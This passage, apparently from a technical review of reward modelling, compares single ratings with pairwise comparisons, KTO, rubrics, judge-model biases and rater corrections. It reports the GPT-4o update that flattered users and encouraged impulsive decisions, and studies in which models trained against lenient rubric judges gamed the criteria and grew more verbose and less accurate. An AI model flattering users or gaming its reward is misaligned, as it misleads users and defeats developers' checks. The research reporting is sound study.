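The pattern fits the theory, because CDPO lost accuracy on style and gained it on substance. But both methods' overall accuracy is close to chance and depends heavily on β, the setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. CDPO scored 65.0% with a low β and 34.0% with a high one, while DPO scored 50.0% and 34.0%. Without error bars, it is hard to know how much of CDPO's advantage would remain in a second run.

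These amounts are comparative feedback that includes the size of each preference. They show that developers lose information by keeping only the winner, but not that people should rate completions one at a time. Developers may recover some of that information by using the "much better" labels that many teams already collect and then discard.

### When the level of a score matters

The better argument for single ratings concerns decisions about whether a completion is good enough. Here the missing zero point of Bradley–Terry scores does matter, because the developer has to measure a completion against a fixed standard:

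| Use of the score | What the score is measured against | Does the level matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of 16 samples | Other samples for the same prompt | No |
| Reinforcement learning with GRPO | The average sample for the same prompt | No |
| Filtering training data | One cut-off for all prompts | Yes |
| Refusing to answer | The lowest acceptable quality | Yes |
| Accepting a step in a longer task | The quality needed to continue | Yes |

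Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a legal question and every one cites an invented case. Picking the highest-scoring answer returns the most convincing invention. A system that can refuse needs a way to detect that even the best answer is bad. If the reward model was trained on ratings from a five-point scale, a developer can set the system to refuse whenever the highest score is below 3. Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ from prompt to prompt, so no single cutoff works for every prompt.

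Rating completions one at a time is also useful when a model works through a task in steps and the reward model must decide whether to accept the next step. For example, an assistant managing files may propose a single command, and the reward model has to judge whether it is safe to run. Picking the better of two commands won't help if both would delete the user's photographs.

Developers can sometimes turn such a decision into a comparison by including the fallback as an option. Raters could compare each legal answer with "I can't answer that reliably", or each command with doing nothing. Setting the fallback's score to zero on every prompt then gives the other scores a fixed reference point. This works when there is an obvious fallback. Filtering training data has no equally natural one, though a developer could write a barely acceptable completion for each prompt to use instead.

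Ratings measure absolute quality only as accurately as the raters judge it. The earlier example assumed that strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of 1 point and that noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Under those assumptions, 19% of raters will give a failing score to a completion whose quality is one point above the cut-off. Averaging the scores of four raters reduces the chance of a failing score to 4%. A dataset with one rating per completion has the right kind of information for applying a cut-off, but it will put many completions near the cut-off on the wrong side.

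### Learning from feedback that arrives one at a time

Often the developer has no choice of format. A chatbot's user sees one answer and may press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Showing two answers each time would slow the conversation, and the developer can't build a pair afterwards because no one else sent the same message in the same conversation.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a training method for this kind of data. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses from a reference point. Like DPO, it trains the language model directly and produces no reward model. It starts from the change in a completion's probability:

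$$r_\theta = \log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \log p_0(y\mid x)$$

Here p_θ is the probability that the model in training writes completion y to prompt x, and p₀ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. A completion of 210 tokens (words or pieces of words), each now 10% more likely than before, has an r of 20. The loss for one completion is then:

$$L = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\left[1-\sigma\left(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\right)\right] & \text{if the label is good}\\ \lambda_U\left[1-\sigma\left(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\right)\right] & \text{if the label is bad}\end{cases}$$

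The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the model's own completions. This average is a standard measure of how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. If z₀ is 5, β is 0.1 and both weights are 1, the completion above has a loss of 0.18 if its label is good and 0.82 if it is bad. Training lowers the loss by making good completions more likely relative to z₀, and bad ones less likely. If r and z₀ both rise by 10, the loss stays the same, so making every completion more likely doesn't lower it.

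Sampling new completions to compute z₀ would be slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with the completion to a different prompt, average r over these mismatched pairs and replace any negative result with zero. They treat z₀ as a fixed number when they update the weights. Leaving z₀ out cut accuracy by about 4 percentage points on each of two reasoning tests.

The setting β controls how soon the loss flattens out. With β at 0.5, the good completion above would have a loss of almost zero and hardly affect training any more. The loss also flattens at the other end, so a completion with a good label and a very low r has little effect on training either. This reduces the harm from labels given by mistake, but correct labels that are hard to learn from may also have little effect.

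The weights λ_D and λ_U balance the good and bad labels. If users give one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest multiplying the loss on good completions by 10 to 15. A developer who has scores instead of thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels can label completions above some score good and those below it bad.

In the first tests of KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback. The KTO model solved 53.5% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 40.0% for the DPO model. KTO still reached 50.0% when they kept only one completion per prompt, which halved the data. On another dataset, a model trained with KTO on one completion per prompt beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, though the margins of error overlap.

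However, Ethayarajh and colleagues made nearly all of these labels from comparisons, by calling the winner of each pair good and the loser bad. Even when one completion was later discarded, the rater had judged the other by comparison. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn from unpaired labels, but not that people can produce good labels without comparing completions. The reference point z₀ doesn't solve this problem, because it is part of the loss and users don't see it when deciding whether to press thumbs-up.

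Later studies have found KTO and DPO closer together. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on the same pairs of maths solutions and tested them on GSM8K:

| Model size (parameters) | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.8% | 34.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 51.2% | 49.1% |
| 3 billion | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| 7 billion | 80.2% | 83.9% |

The low scores at 3 billion parameters come mostly from answers in the wrong format. Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with 20 methods, five times each, and none of the methods, including KTO, beat DPO by a statistically significant margin. The lead changes with model size, but there is no reliable estimate of how much the 7-billion result would vary between runs.

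In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025), KTO and every other method tested worked on split preference pairs, and some methods beat DPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as effective in practice, but warns that holding parts of the loss fixed during updates could interfere with convergence. Its own method did better on Anthropic's dialogue data.

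The strongest evidence against learning from completions separately comes from Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They tuned a range of methods under the same conditions and found that quality depended mainly on whether the loss used the difference between two completions or treated each separately. Losses based on the difference did better. The main comparison left out KTO but included four other methods that score completions separately.

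Gorbatovski and colleagues trace the result to biases that differ from prompt to prompt. If even the chosen answer to a hard prompt is poor, a loss that treats completions separately still pushes its score above a fixed level, while a loss based on the difference only pushes it above the rejected answer's score. Filtering and refusing require that fixed level, but it can be a drawback when the goal is just to train a better language model. Their data consisted of pairs, though, and a developer with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can't use a loss that needs two completions.

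### A study in which people judged one clip at a time

In a user study, White and colleagues used people's feedback on video clips one or two seconds long to teach a simulated robot to move. People rated a single clip by choosing a category, such as good or bad, and compared two clips by picking the better one.

The method adjusts for how strict each rater is. A reward model predicts a total reward for each clip, and the method rescales these predictions to run from 0 to 1. It then sets the boundaries between categories so that each category contains as many clips as the rater put in it. If someone calls 30 of 100 clips good, the boundary falls between the 70th and 71st lowest predictions. If a stricter rater calls only 10 good, it falls between the 90th and 91st.

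The chance that a clip with predicted reward R belongs to category i depends on the category's lower and upper boundaries, Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁:

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(R-B_i)(R-B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(R-B_j)(R-B_{j+1})}}$$

The constant k sets how sharply the categories separate. Suppose the boundary between bad and good is at 0.7, k is 30 and a clip scores 0.75. The formula then gives the clip an 82% chance of being good. The loss is the negative logarithm of the chance the formula assigned to the person's choice.

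Twenty non-experts took part in the study. Seven trained a running robot called Cheetah, seven trained a swimming robot, and six tried to teach a hopping robot to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing two clips at a time, in random order. They averaged 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Because each comparison involves two clips, people judged more clips per minute when comparing (17.4).

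Training on ratings worked about as well as training on comparisons for Cheetah and better for the swimmer. For the backflip, White and colleagues judged that the best robot trained on ratings came closer to what they wanted. Participants reported in questionnaires that rating was less demanding and less discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally. The groups were small, and one person's ratings for Cheetah produced a robot that performed very badly. Ratings had a clearer advantage among the three best participants for Cheetah and the three best for the swimmer, but White and colleagues selected those people after seeing the results.

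Participants also watched sample videos of desired and undesired behaviour before they began, so the study doesn't test whether novices can rate without a reference point. A two-second clip is also much easier to take in than a page of legal advice. The study does show that non-experts can give useful ratings when the goal is simple and they have seen examples.

When one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips, three to seven rating categories worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues note that their method isn't designed to distinguish between clips in the same category, and that ratings may become less consistent as people tire. They suggest starting with ratings, to learn quickly what is good and bad, and then using comparisons to refine the result.

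### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

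OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

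The episode looks like a failure of single-completion feedback, and the format may well have contributed. Someone who asks about a bad business plan may give a thumbs-up to a response that praises it and never learn which risks the response left out. Hsee's experiments suggest that people often overlook this kind of flaw when they have nothing to compare against.

But seeing a frank answer beside the flattering one wouldn't necessarily help, because users may prefer the flattery. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in which models did well on comparison-based measures by being sycophantic, polishing their style or writing longer answers. A small group of users tried OpenAI's update before its release, and the results suggested that they liked it. OpenAI says such tests generally look at side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage. It didn't publish the side-by-side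 results for this update, so they may have differed from the rest.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded well. These testers differed from ordinary users in experience and in what they were looking for, so their doubts are weak evidence about the rating format. To find out whether the format mattered, OpenAI would have to show the same users flattering and frank answers both singly and in pairs. If users favoured flattery just as much in pairs, switching from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to comparisons wouldn't have prevented the problem.

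Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including any thumbs-up data is risky. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could act on both views by keeping thumbs-ups out of the reward and using thumbs-downs to find bad answers for experts to examine.

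## The case for giving the rater a reference point

Hsee's students could judge a CD changer's sound quality without seeing a second one once they knew the usual range of distortion. If the same is true of completions, single ratings fail because the rater has no reference point. A developer can supply one without a second completion by describing what each score means, showing completions with known scores, or providing a good answer to measure against. Two other remedies correct the scores after the rater has given them.

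Some of these remedies would also keep what comparisons lose, a fixed level for deciding whether a completion is good enough.

### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric for a five-point scale describes each score. For the question about the blue sky, a 5 might mean "correct, and a ten-year-old would understand every word", a 3 "correct, but uses a term that a child wouldn't know", and a 1 "wrong". A rater who reads the completion about Rayleigh scattering can give it a 3 without seeing any other completion.

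A checklist replaces the scale with yes/no questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out the usual way to turn the answers into a reward. Each criterion k has a weight w, which is positive for something the completion should contain and negative for something it should avoid. A judge model sets g to 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't:

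$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose the prompt asks about a painkiller, and the criteria are "states the maximum daily dose" (weight 5), "warns against alcohol" (weight 3) and "recommends doubling a missed dose" (weight −2). A completion that states the maximum dose, omits the alcohol warning and doesn't recommend doubling a missed dose scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7, without anyone having to decide what 7 out of 10 means.

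People can rate single answers very consistently with a detailed enough standard. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 handwritten answers from high-school maths exams, each with a reference solution and a rubric that awards points step by step. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, the score matched the expert's exactly for 82% of them and never differed by two points or more. Both graders had the rubric, so the result doesn't show how much of their agreement came from it. A standard for maths is also easier to specify than one for tone or clarity.

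Judge models did much worse with the same materials. The best of the four, Qwen 3.5 Plus, matched the expert's score on 37.9% of the answers and missed by at least two points on 26.3%. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had similar results when they asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. Three judge models received the same rubric and nine-point scale as the scientists, but the correlation between their scores and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. Most of the models' scores fell just above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use the extremes raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points, so describing the scores doesn't necessarily stop a model from bunching them.

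Even the layout of a rubric can change a model's scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5. On one benchmark, this changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores and 46% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats picking a score from a rubric as a multiple-choice question and finds that judge models favour options in certain positions. It proposes rating each completion several times, with every score appearing equally often in each position, and combining the results. This removes the position bias but multiplies the computation needed.

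Checklist questions are easier, but each one still has a threshold, because the judge must decide how much is enough to meet the criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three frontier models on medical questions. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 62%. Nearly all of Qwen's errors were too generous. It gave credit that the majority withheld on 37% of criteria and did the reverse on only 1%.

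Training can then exploit a lenient judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter language model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and looked at the criteria the model had newly learned to satisfy. The three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of these early in medical training and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was giving full credit for a two-part criterion when the completion covered only one part. Splitting such criteria in two should help, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

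None of these experiments isolates the effect of a rubric, which would require the same judges to rate the same completions with and without one. MENLO, a study of how much models' answers in 47 languages sound like a native speaker's, makes this comparison.

### What a rubric leaves out

A completion can meet every criterion in a rubric and still be bad in a way the rubric doesn't cover. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by comparing their trained model with the model they started from. They used the medical run with the stronger judge so that mistakes in applying the rubric would matter less. Frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't. The judges saw two completions at once in both tests, so the reversal came from the rubric and not from the format.

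On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics' weighting may explain this, since criteria that reward a completion for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Facts to include are easy to list, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead. The trained model wrote longer completions with more claims, including more false ones.

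These verdicts come from models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They describe the link between the weights and the decline as a correlation. Most of their rubrics came from an automated process, but the pattern also appeared on HealthBench, where doctors wrote the criteria.

Several groups have tried to repair rubrics during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes criteria from the reward, using the same reduced rubric for every completion to a prompt, so that the language model can't rely on a fixed template. This makes the existing criteria harder to game but can't add a missing one. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria in response to the language model's errors while keeping the original requirements. This can catch a new kind of failure if it is detected as a failure during training.

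Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some aspects of quality got worse as the total rubric score rose. They compare completions on each aspect separately, so that an aspect with many criteria doesn't outweigh one with few. To find aspects missing from the rubric, they look for qualities that overall preferences favour but the rubric doesn't reward. They report generally better completions in chat, science and medicine. But their solution depends on someone judging completions as a whole, which is the task the rubric was supposed to replace. A rubric can therefore make ratings against a known standard more consistent, but developers still need another kind of judgement to find out what the standard lacks.

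### Graded examples

An example can define a score more concretely than a description can. A developer might show raters the completion about Rayleigh scattering, tell them it deserves a 3, and ask them to score a new one. Every rater then scores the new completion by comparing it with the same known one. The sample videos in White and colleagues' study served a similar purpose.

Examples risk pulling scores towards themselves. If raters of text behave like people identifying tones, those who have just read an example of a 4 may give too many 4s. Li and colleagues began their study after noticing a broadly similar, unwanted shift in a judge model that scored a financial assistant. Adding one example of a 4 to the judge's instructions changed its scores for unrelated completions.

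They then measured how many scores changed when the judge saw a reference answer to the same prompt, labelled as a 5. The last column repeats the test of reversing the rubric:

| Judge | Scores changed by the labelled answer: BiGGen Bench | Scores changed by the labelled answer: FLASK | Scores changed by reversing the rubric: BiGGen Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 46% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39% | 45% | 24% |
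| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 45% | 29% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 35% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 41% | 46% |

The smallest model's scores were the least steady when the rubric changed order, but no less steady than the others' when it saw a labelled answer. Some of the changes after seeing a labelled answer may be corrections, since Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which reference answers made judge models more accurate. The percentages also count rises and falls alike, so they don't show whether scores moved towards the example.

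A developer could test whether examples pull scores toward their own ratings by having raters score the same completions after seeing an example of a 2, and again after seeing an example of a 4. If the average score is higher after the 4, the examples are having this effect. Showing an example of every score might balance it, but raters would have more to read.

### A reference answer or the judge's own attempt

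For questions with one right answer, the rater can simply check the completion against it. When nobody has supplied that answer, a judge model can write its own first. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with 11 judge models, in three steps:

1. The judge answers the question without seeing anyone else's answer.
2. A new prompt shows the judge the question, its own answer labelled as the reference, and the answer to be judged.
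3. The judge explains its reasoning and labels the second answer correct or incorrect.

In one example, Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. He has 17 left according to the reference, but the answer being judged is 11, so the judge should reject it.

The ordinary prompt already told the judge to solve the problem itself before deciding. Even so, judges often accepted other models' wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly on their own. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, labelled answers to MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, as correct about 20 percentage points more often than they were. A visible reference should help in such cases, because these judges could answer the questions but didn't use that ability when grading.

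Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between whether a judge answered a question correctly and whether it correctly judged an answer to that question, controlling for whether the judged answer was right. The correlation never exceeded 0.5 in 33 combinations of judge and dataset when the judge had the ordinary prompt. Giving the judge its own answer as a reference raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average, and to above 0.5 in 22 of the combinations.

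A higher correlation means that the judge's verdicts depend more on its own answers, including the wrong ones, not that its judging is more accurate. If the judge had worked out that Leo has 11 apples, it might reject a correct answer of 17. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary judging only for models that answered more than half of the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues expect that threshold to vary between datasets. Small models may need a reference answer most and be least able to write a good one, but a stronger model or a person could write it for them.

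When a prompt has many good answers, a rater who compares a completion with a single reference essay may mark down an equally good essay that takes another approach. Human raters also bring their own reference points. In Bao and colleagues' study, scientists were more willing to adopt AI-generated hypotheses that resembled their own, even after the analysis controlled for their ratings of each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and likelihood of being true.

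Mao and colleagues' results on exam answers are somewhat reassuring about this. They examined 64 cases in which Gemini 3 Pro, working from a rubric and a reference solution, gave a score that differed from the expert's by two points or more. In 26 cases the two scores reflected different views of how severe an error was, often because the model gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, which the model tended not to penalise, and the other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual layout. None was classed as a failure to recognise a student's insight. The judge's main fault was leniency, at least in maths, where a rubric can award points for steps that don't match the reference.

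For open-ended prompts, the wording of the question can reduce the risk. *Each Prompt Matters* has its judge decide whether an output is at least as good as the reference, so an answer can pass without resembling it. This makes the question a comparison again, but the reference is the same for every completion, so it can serve as a cut-off.

### Correcting each rater's scale afterwards

A developer who already has ratings can't give the raters a reference point, but can estimate how strict each rater was. The simplest correction is to subtract each rater's average from their scores. If a strict rater gives three completions 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient one gives three others 3, 4 and 5, both sets become −1, 0 and +1.

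This correction removes only the rater's offset if both raters received completions of similar quality. If the second rater's completions were two points better, it also removes a real difference in quality. Random assignment makes large differences unlikely, but the average of a few scores is a poor guide to strictness. Suppose that quality varies between completions with a standard deviation of 1 point, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of five ratings will then typically misjudge the rater's offset by 0.5 points, and the average of 50 ratings by 0.16. The method therefore suits a small team of raters who each score hundreds of completions better than it suits thousands of users who each rate two.

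Bao and colleagues used this correction to analyse what made scientists willing to adopt a hypothesis. They separated each scientist's average rating from how far each hypothesis's rating was from that average. Because each scientist rated hypotheses for a different paper, a low average could mean a strict scientist or a weak set of hypotheses. Subtracting the average doesn't separate these two explanations, so the corrected ratings give a reliable order within each set but can't be used to compare hypotheses across papers.

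Judge models can need a similar correction for a bias towards certain numbers. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a method by Asato and colleagues that prompts a model for random numbers to measure this bias, then adjusts the probabilities of its scores to compensate. If the model produced 4 too often, the method would lower the probability of a score of 4. This can shift scores away from an overused number, but it can't separate two completions that the model judges equally good.

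### Turning one rater's scores into pairs

Pairing completions that the same person rated cancels that person's general tendency to score high or low, without having to estimate it. Bao and colleagues did this to train a reward model. They sent each scientist five AI-generated hypotheses based on one of the scientist's own papers and asked for scores from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

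Suppose a scientist's novelty scores, in order, are 8, 6, 5, 5 and 2. They form ten pairs, nine without a tie. Bao and colleagues kept only neighbouring pairs and dropped ties, which leaves 8 over 6, 6 over 5, and 5 over 2. The other pairs follow from these, and including them led the model to memorise the training data, with accuracy of about 90% in training but below 60% on new pairs.

They trained Qwen3-14B on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and a margin proportional to the gap between the two scores, so the conversion didn't have to discard the size of the preference. The best weight for the margin was high in biology and social science, low in chemistry and zero in medicine. The table gives the share of held-out pairs that each model put in the same order as the scientist:

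| Model | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' pairs, tested in biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' pairs, tested in social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, eight billion parameters | 49% | 53% | 55% |

Two conference reviewers agree about which of two submissions is better 61% of the time, though Bao and colleagues took that figure from a separate set of paper reviews.

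The results show that converted ratings can train a useful reward model, but not that conversion beats training on the ratings themselves, because Skywork wasn't trained on these scientists' judgements. Bao and colleagues also trained a much simpler model on novelty ratings sorted into four classes. It performed close to chance, but it differed from Qwen3-14B in so many ways that the format may explain little of the gap.

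Converting ratings into pairs also requires one person to rate several completions to the same prompt, which thumbs-up data rarely provides. The scientists each received five hypotheses together and could compare them, as in side-by-side scoring. Like any comparison, the pairs don't show how high or low the original scores were.

### Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation

The remaining remedy supplies the reference point during training, so that a small judge can later rate completions without one. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) considers a judge that rates whether a single completion meets a criterion, such as containing no invented facts. Labels on separate completions leave the criterion ambiguous. If the good examples are also shorter and more polite than the bad ones, the labels don't show which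 difference they are based on.

One method pairs each labelled completion with a new one that is intended to be nearly identical but to deserve the opposite label. For example, if a source text says a museum opens at nine and a completion labelled good repeats this, the new completion might say the museum opens at ten. The two have the same topic, length and style, so only the invented time can explain the difference in labels.

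DeepSeek-V3.2 writes a partner for each completion. DeepSeek-R1 then judges which of the two meets the criterion, once in each order. If both judgments match the original label, the pair enters the training data in both orders. Otherwise DeepSeek-V3.2 tries again, up to a fixed number of times. Judging by the published row counts, between 85% and 99% of completions got a partner, depending on the criterion.

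Zangooei and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on the single labels and the pairs together, with a separate set of added weights for each of six criteria. Every training example includes written reasoning before the verdict. At test time the judge always takes one completion as input and outputs yes or no.

They measured performance by macro-F1. F1 for a label combines two shares: how many of the judge's uses of the label are right, and how many of the completions that deserve the label receive it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, and 100 is perfect:

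| Criterion | Untrained | Pairs only | Single labels only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads as human-written | 64.0 | 64.7 | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| No criminal content | 67.5 | 68.3 | 89.4 | 91.3 |
| No harmful content | 76.4 | 79.7 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| No invented facts | 88.7 | 90.8 | 94.9 | 99.6 |
| Tool settings come from the conversation | 71.6 | 70.4 | 88.8 | 89.9 |
| Factually correct | 78.5 | 81.6 | 94.5 | 97.7 |
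| Average | 74.5 | 75.9 | 87.9 | 90.4 |

Training on pairs alone raised the untrained judge's average by 1.4 points, while training on single labels raised it by 13.4. Comparisons teach the judge to rank completions but don't set the level of its scores. A judge that gives passing completions a 3 and failing ones a 1, but accepts anything above 0, ranks every pair correctly and still accepts every bad completion. Single labels correct the threshold directly. Adding pairs to the single labels raised the average by another 2.5 points, which fits the idea that pairs show the judge which differences should decide whether a completion passes.

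Zangooei and colleagues explain why one model can use both kinds of data without the pairs disturbing the threshold. For a single weight θ, training on both ends up at approximately:

$$\theta_{\text{both}} = \frac{w h_s \theta_s + (1-w) h_p \theta_p}{w h_s + (1-w) h_p}$$

Here θₛ and θₚ are the weight's best values for single labels and for pairs, and w is the share of single labels in the training data. The curvatures hₛ and hₚ measure how sharply each loss rises as the weight moves away from its best value. Pairs barely constrain a weight that moves only the threshold, so for such a weight hₚ might be 0.1 while hₛ is 4. If θₛ is 0, θₚ is 1 and w is 0.5, the weight ends up at about 0.02, almost exactly its best value for single labels.

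Earlier work had instead trained one model on each format and averaged their weights. An equal average would move this weight to 0.5, halfway to a value that the pairs had hardly determined. Averaging did worse in the experiment. Even with the best mix for each criterion, it scored 86.6, lower than single labels alone. The formula offers a plausible explanation but doesn't prove it, because it is an approximation that treats each loss as a smooth bowl.

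The larger models' results also suggest that a written criterion isn't enough to set a threshold. Without training on the labels, GPT 5.6 averaged 76.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 78.6, although both beat the trained small judge on tool settings. The small judge had an advantage because it was trained on labels produced in the same way as the test labels.

There are several reasons for caution about the 2.5 points. Training on both formats used about twice as many examples (1,538 instead of 792 for invented facts), so we can't tell whether the judge gained from comparing completions or just from seeing more of them near the threshold. Each partner has a known label, so Zangooei and colleagues could have checked this by adding the partners as single labelled completions. They also trained each version only once, and the gain on harmful content is about as large as the variation between repeated tests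 of the same judge.

Some partners also differ greatly from the original completions. In the worked example, the prompt asks how to pickpocket a stranger. The original completion gives instructions, and the partner is a polite refusal. The two differ in tone and purpose as well as in safety, so a judge could learn that refusals pass without learning what makes instructions harmful. The second model checks that the labels are right, but not that the edit was small.

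All six criteria have a yes/no answer, and most concern a specific fault. General quality has no single threshold, and a completion can be better in one way and worse in another, so the result may not carry over to scores from 1 to 5. Zangooei and colleagues suggest extending the method by writing a partner one level above or below each completion, which would give the judge a pair on either side of every boundary. They haven't tested this extension, which would require a rubric clear enough for a model to deliberately turn a 3 into a 4.

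## How many ratings a comparison is worth

A developer can compensate for weak labels by buying more of them. If single ratings are weaker supervision than comparisons, a reward model needs more than 1,000 ratings to match the accuracy it would reach with 1,000 comparisons, and it is useful to know how many more.

How many ratings a comparison is worth depends on whether the developer counts labels or completions read. Raters read one completion for each rating and two for each comparison, so comparisons can give more information than ratings per label but less per completion read. The number also depends on whether the developer wants to know which completion is better or how much better it is.

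### Noise per label decides

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, compared ratings with comparisons for the same number of labels. Their model has d items, each with a hidden quality, and n labels. A rating is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with variance σ_c². A comparison adds noise with variance σ_o² to the difference between two qualities and records only which item comes out ahead. They assume that no rater is stricter than another, and that raters either score every item equally often or compare every pair equally often.

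The theorem concerns the average squared error per item that the best estimation method can guarantee, even for the least favourable set of qualities. For large n it is:

$$\text{Ratings: } \frac{d\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\quad \text{Comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

The formula for ratings is the variance of an average. With 10 completions and 1,000 ratings, each completion gets 100 ratings, and their average has a hundredth of the variance of one rating. The formula for comparisons contains the same d/n, so doubling the number of labels halves the error bounds in both formats. The ratio between the bounds stays the same as the dataset grows, so which format is more accurate depends on the noise in a single label. Shah and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure that noise first, by collecting a few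 labels of each kind on items with known answers.

The constants are too loose to show where one format becomes better than the other. The term κ equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the best item the model allows beats the worst, and it is at most 1/4, when all the items are nearly equal. Even then, the upper bound is 400,000 times the lower one. The theorem guarantees that comparisons are better if their noise variance is less than 1/80 of the ratings' noise variance, and that ratings are better if the comparisons' noise variance is more than 5,000 times theirs. Almost any real pair of formats would fall between these thresholds. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, kept the same rule and left the exact boundary to future work.

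The bounds also get worse as κ shrinks, because comparisons give little information about the size of a large gap. If A wins 51 comparisons out of 100 instead of 50, the estimated gap grows by 0.025 standard deviations of the noise. If A wins 99 instead of 98, it grows by 0.27, so one chance result changes the estimate about ten times as much. If A wins all 100, the results put no upper limit on the gap. In the 2015 analysis, the worst-case error grows without limit as the model allows items to lie further apart.

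The order of two such items is still easy to learn. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) points out that an estimation error reverses their order only if it is larger than the gap between them. A developer who only needs the best of 16 samples loses little by not knowing how much worse the worst one is.

The choice of pairs also matters. Shah and colleagues found that comparing every item with a single reference is as good as comparing every pair, up to a constant factor. With a fixed number of labels per item, the worst-case error per item stays roughly constant in both designs as the number of items grows. If raters instead compare each item only with the next, errors add up along the chain, and the worst-case error per item grows at least in proportion to the number of items. Joining the ends of the chain into a ring doesn't prevent this growth. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3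 Nano* compares completions in a ring but also collects a score for each one, so the result doesn't apply to it directly.

Some developers already compare completions with a fixed reference answer, and the result for a single reference supports this. The reference has to be similar in quality to the completions, because if every completion beats it, the comparisons don't show which completions are better.

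### An exchange rate for two completions

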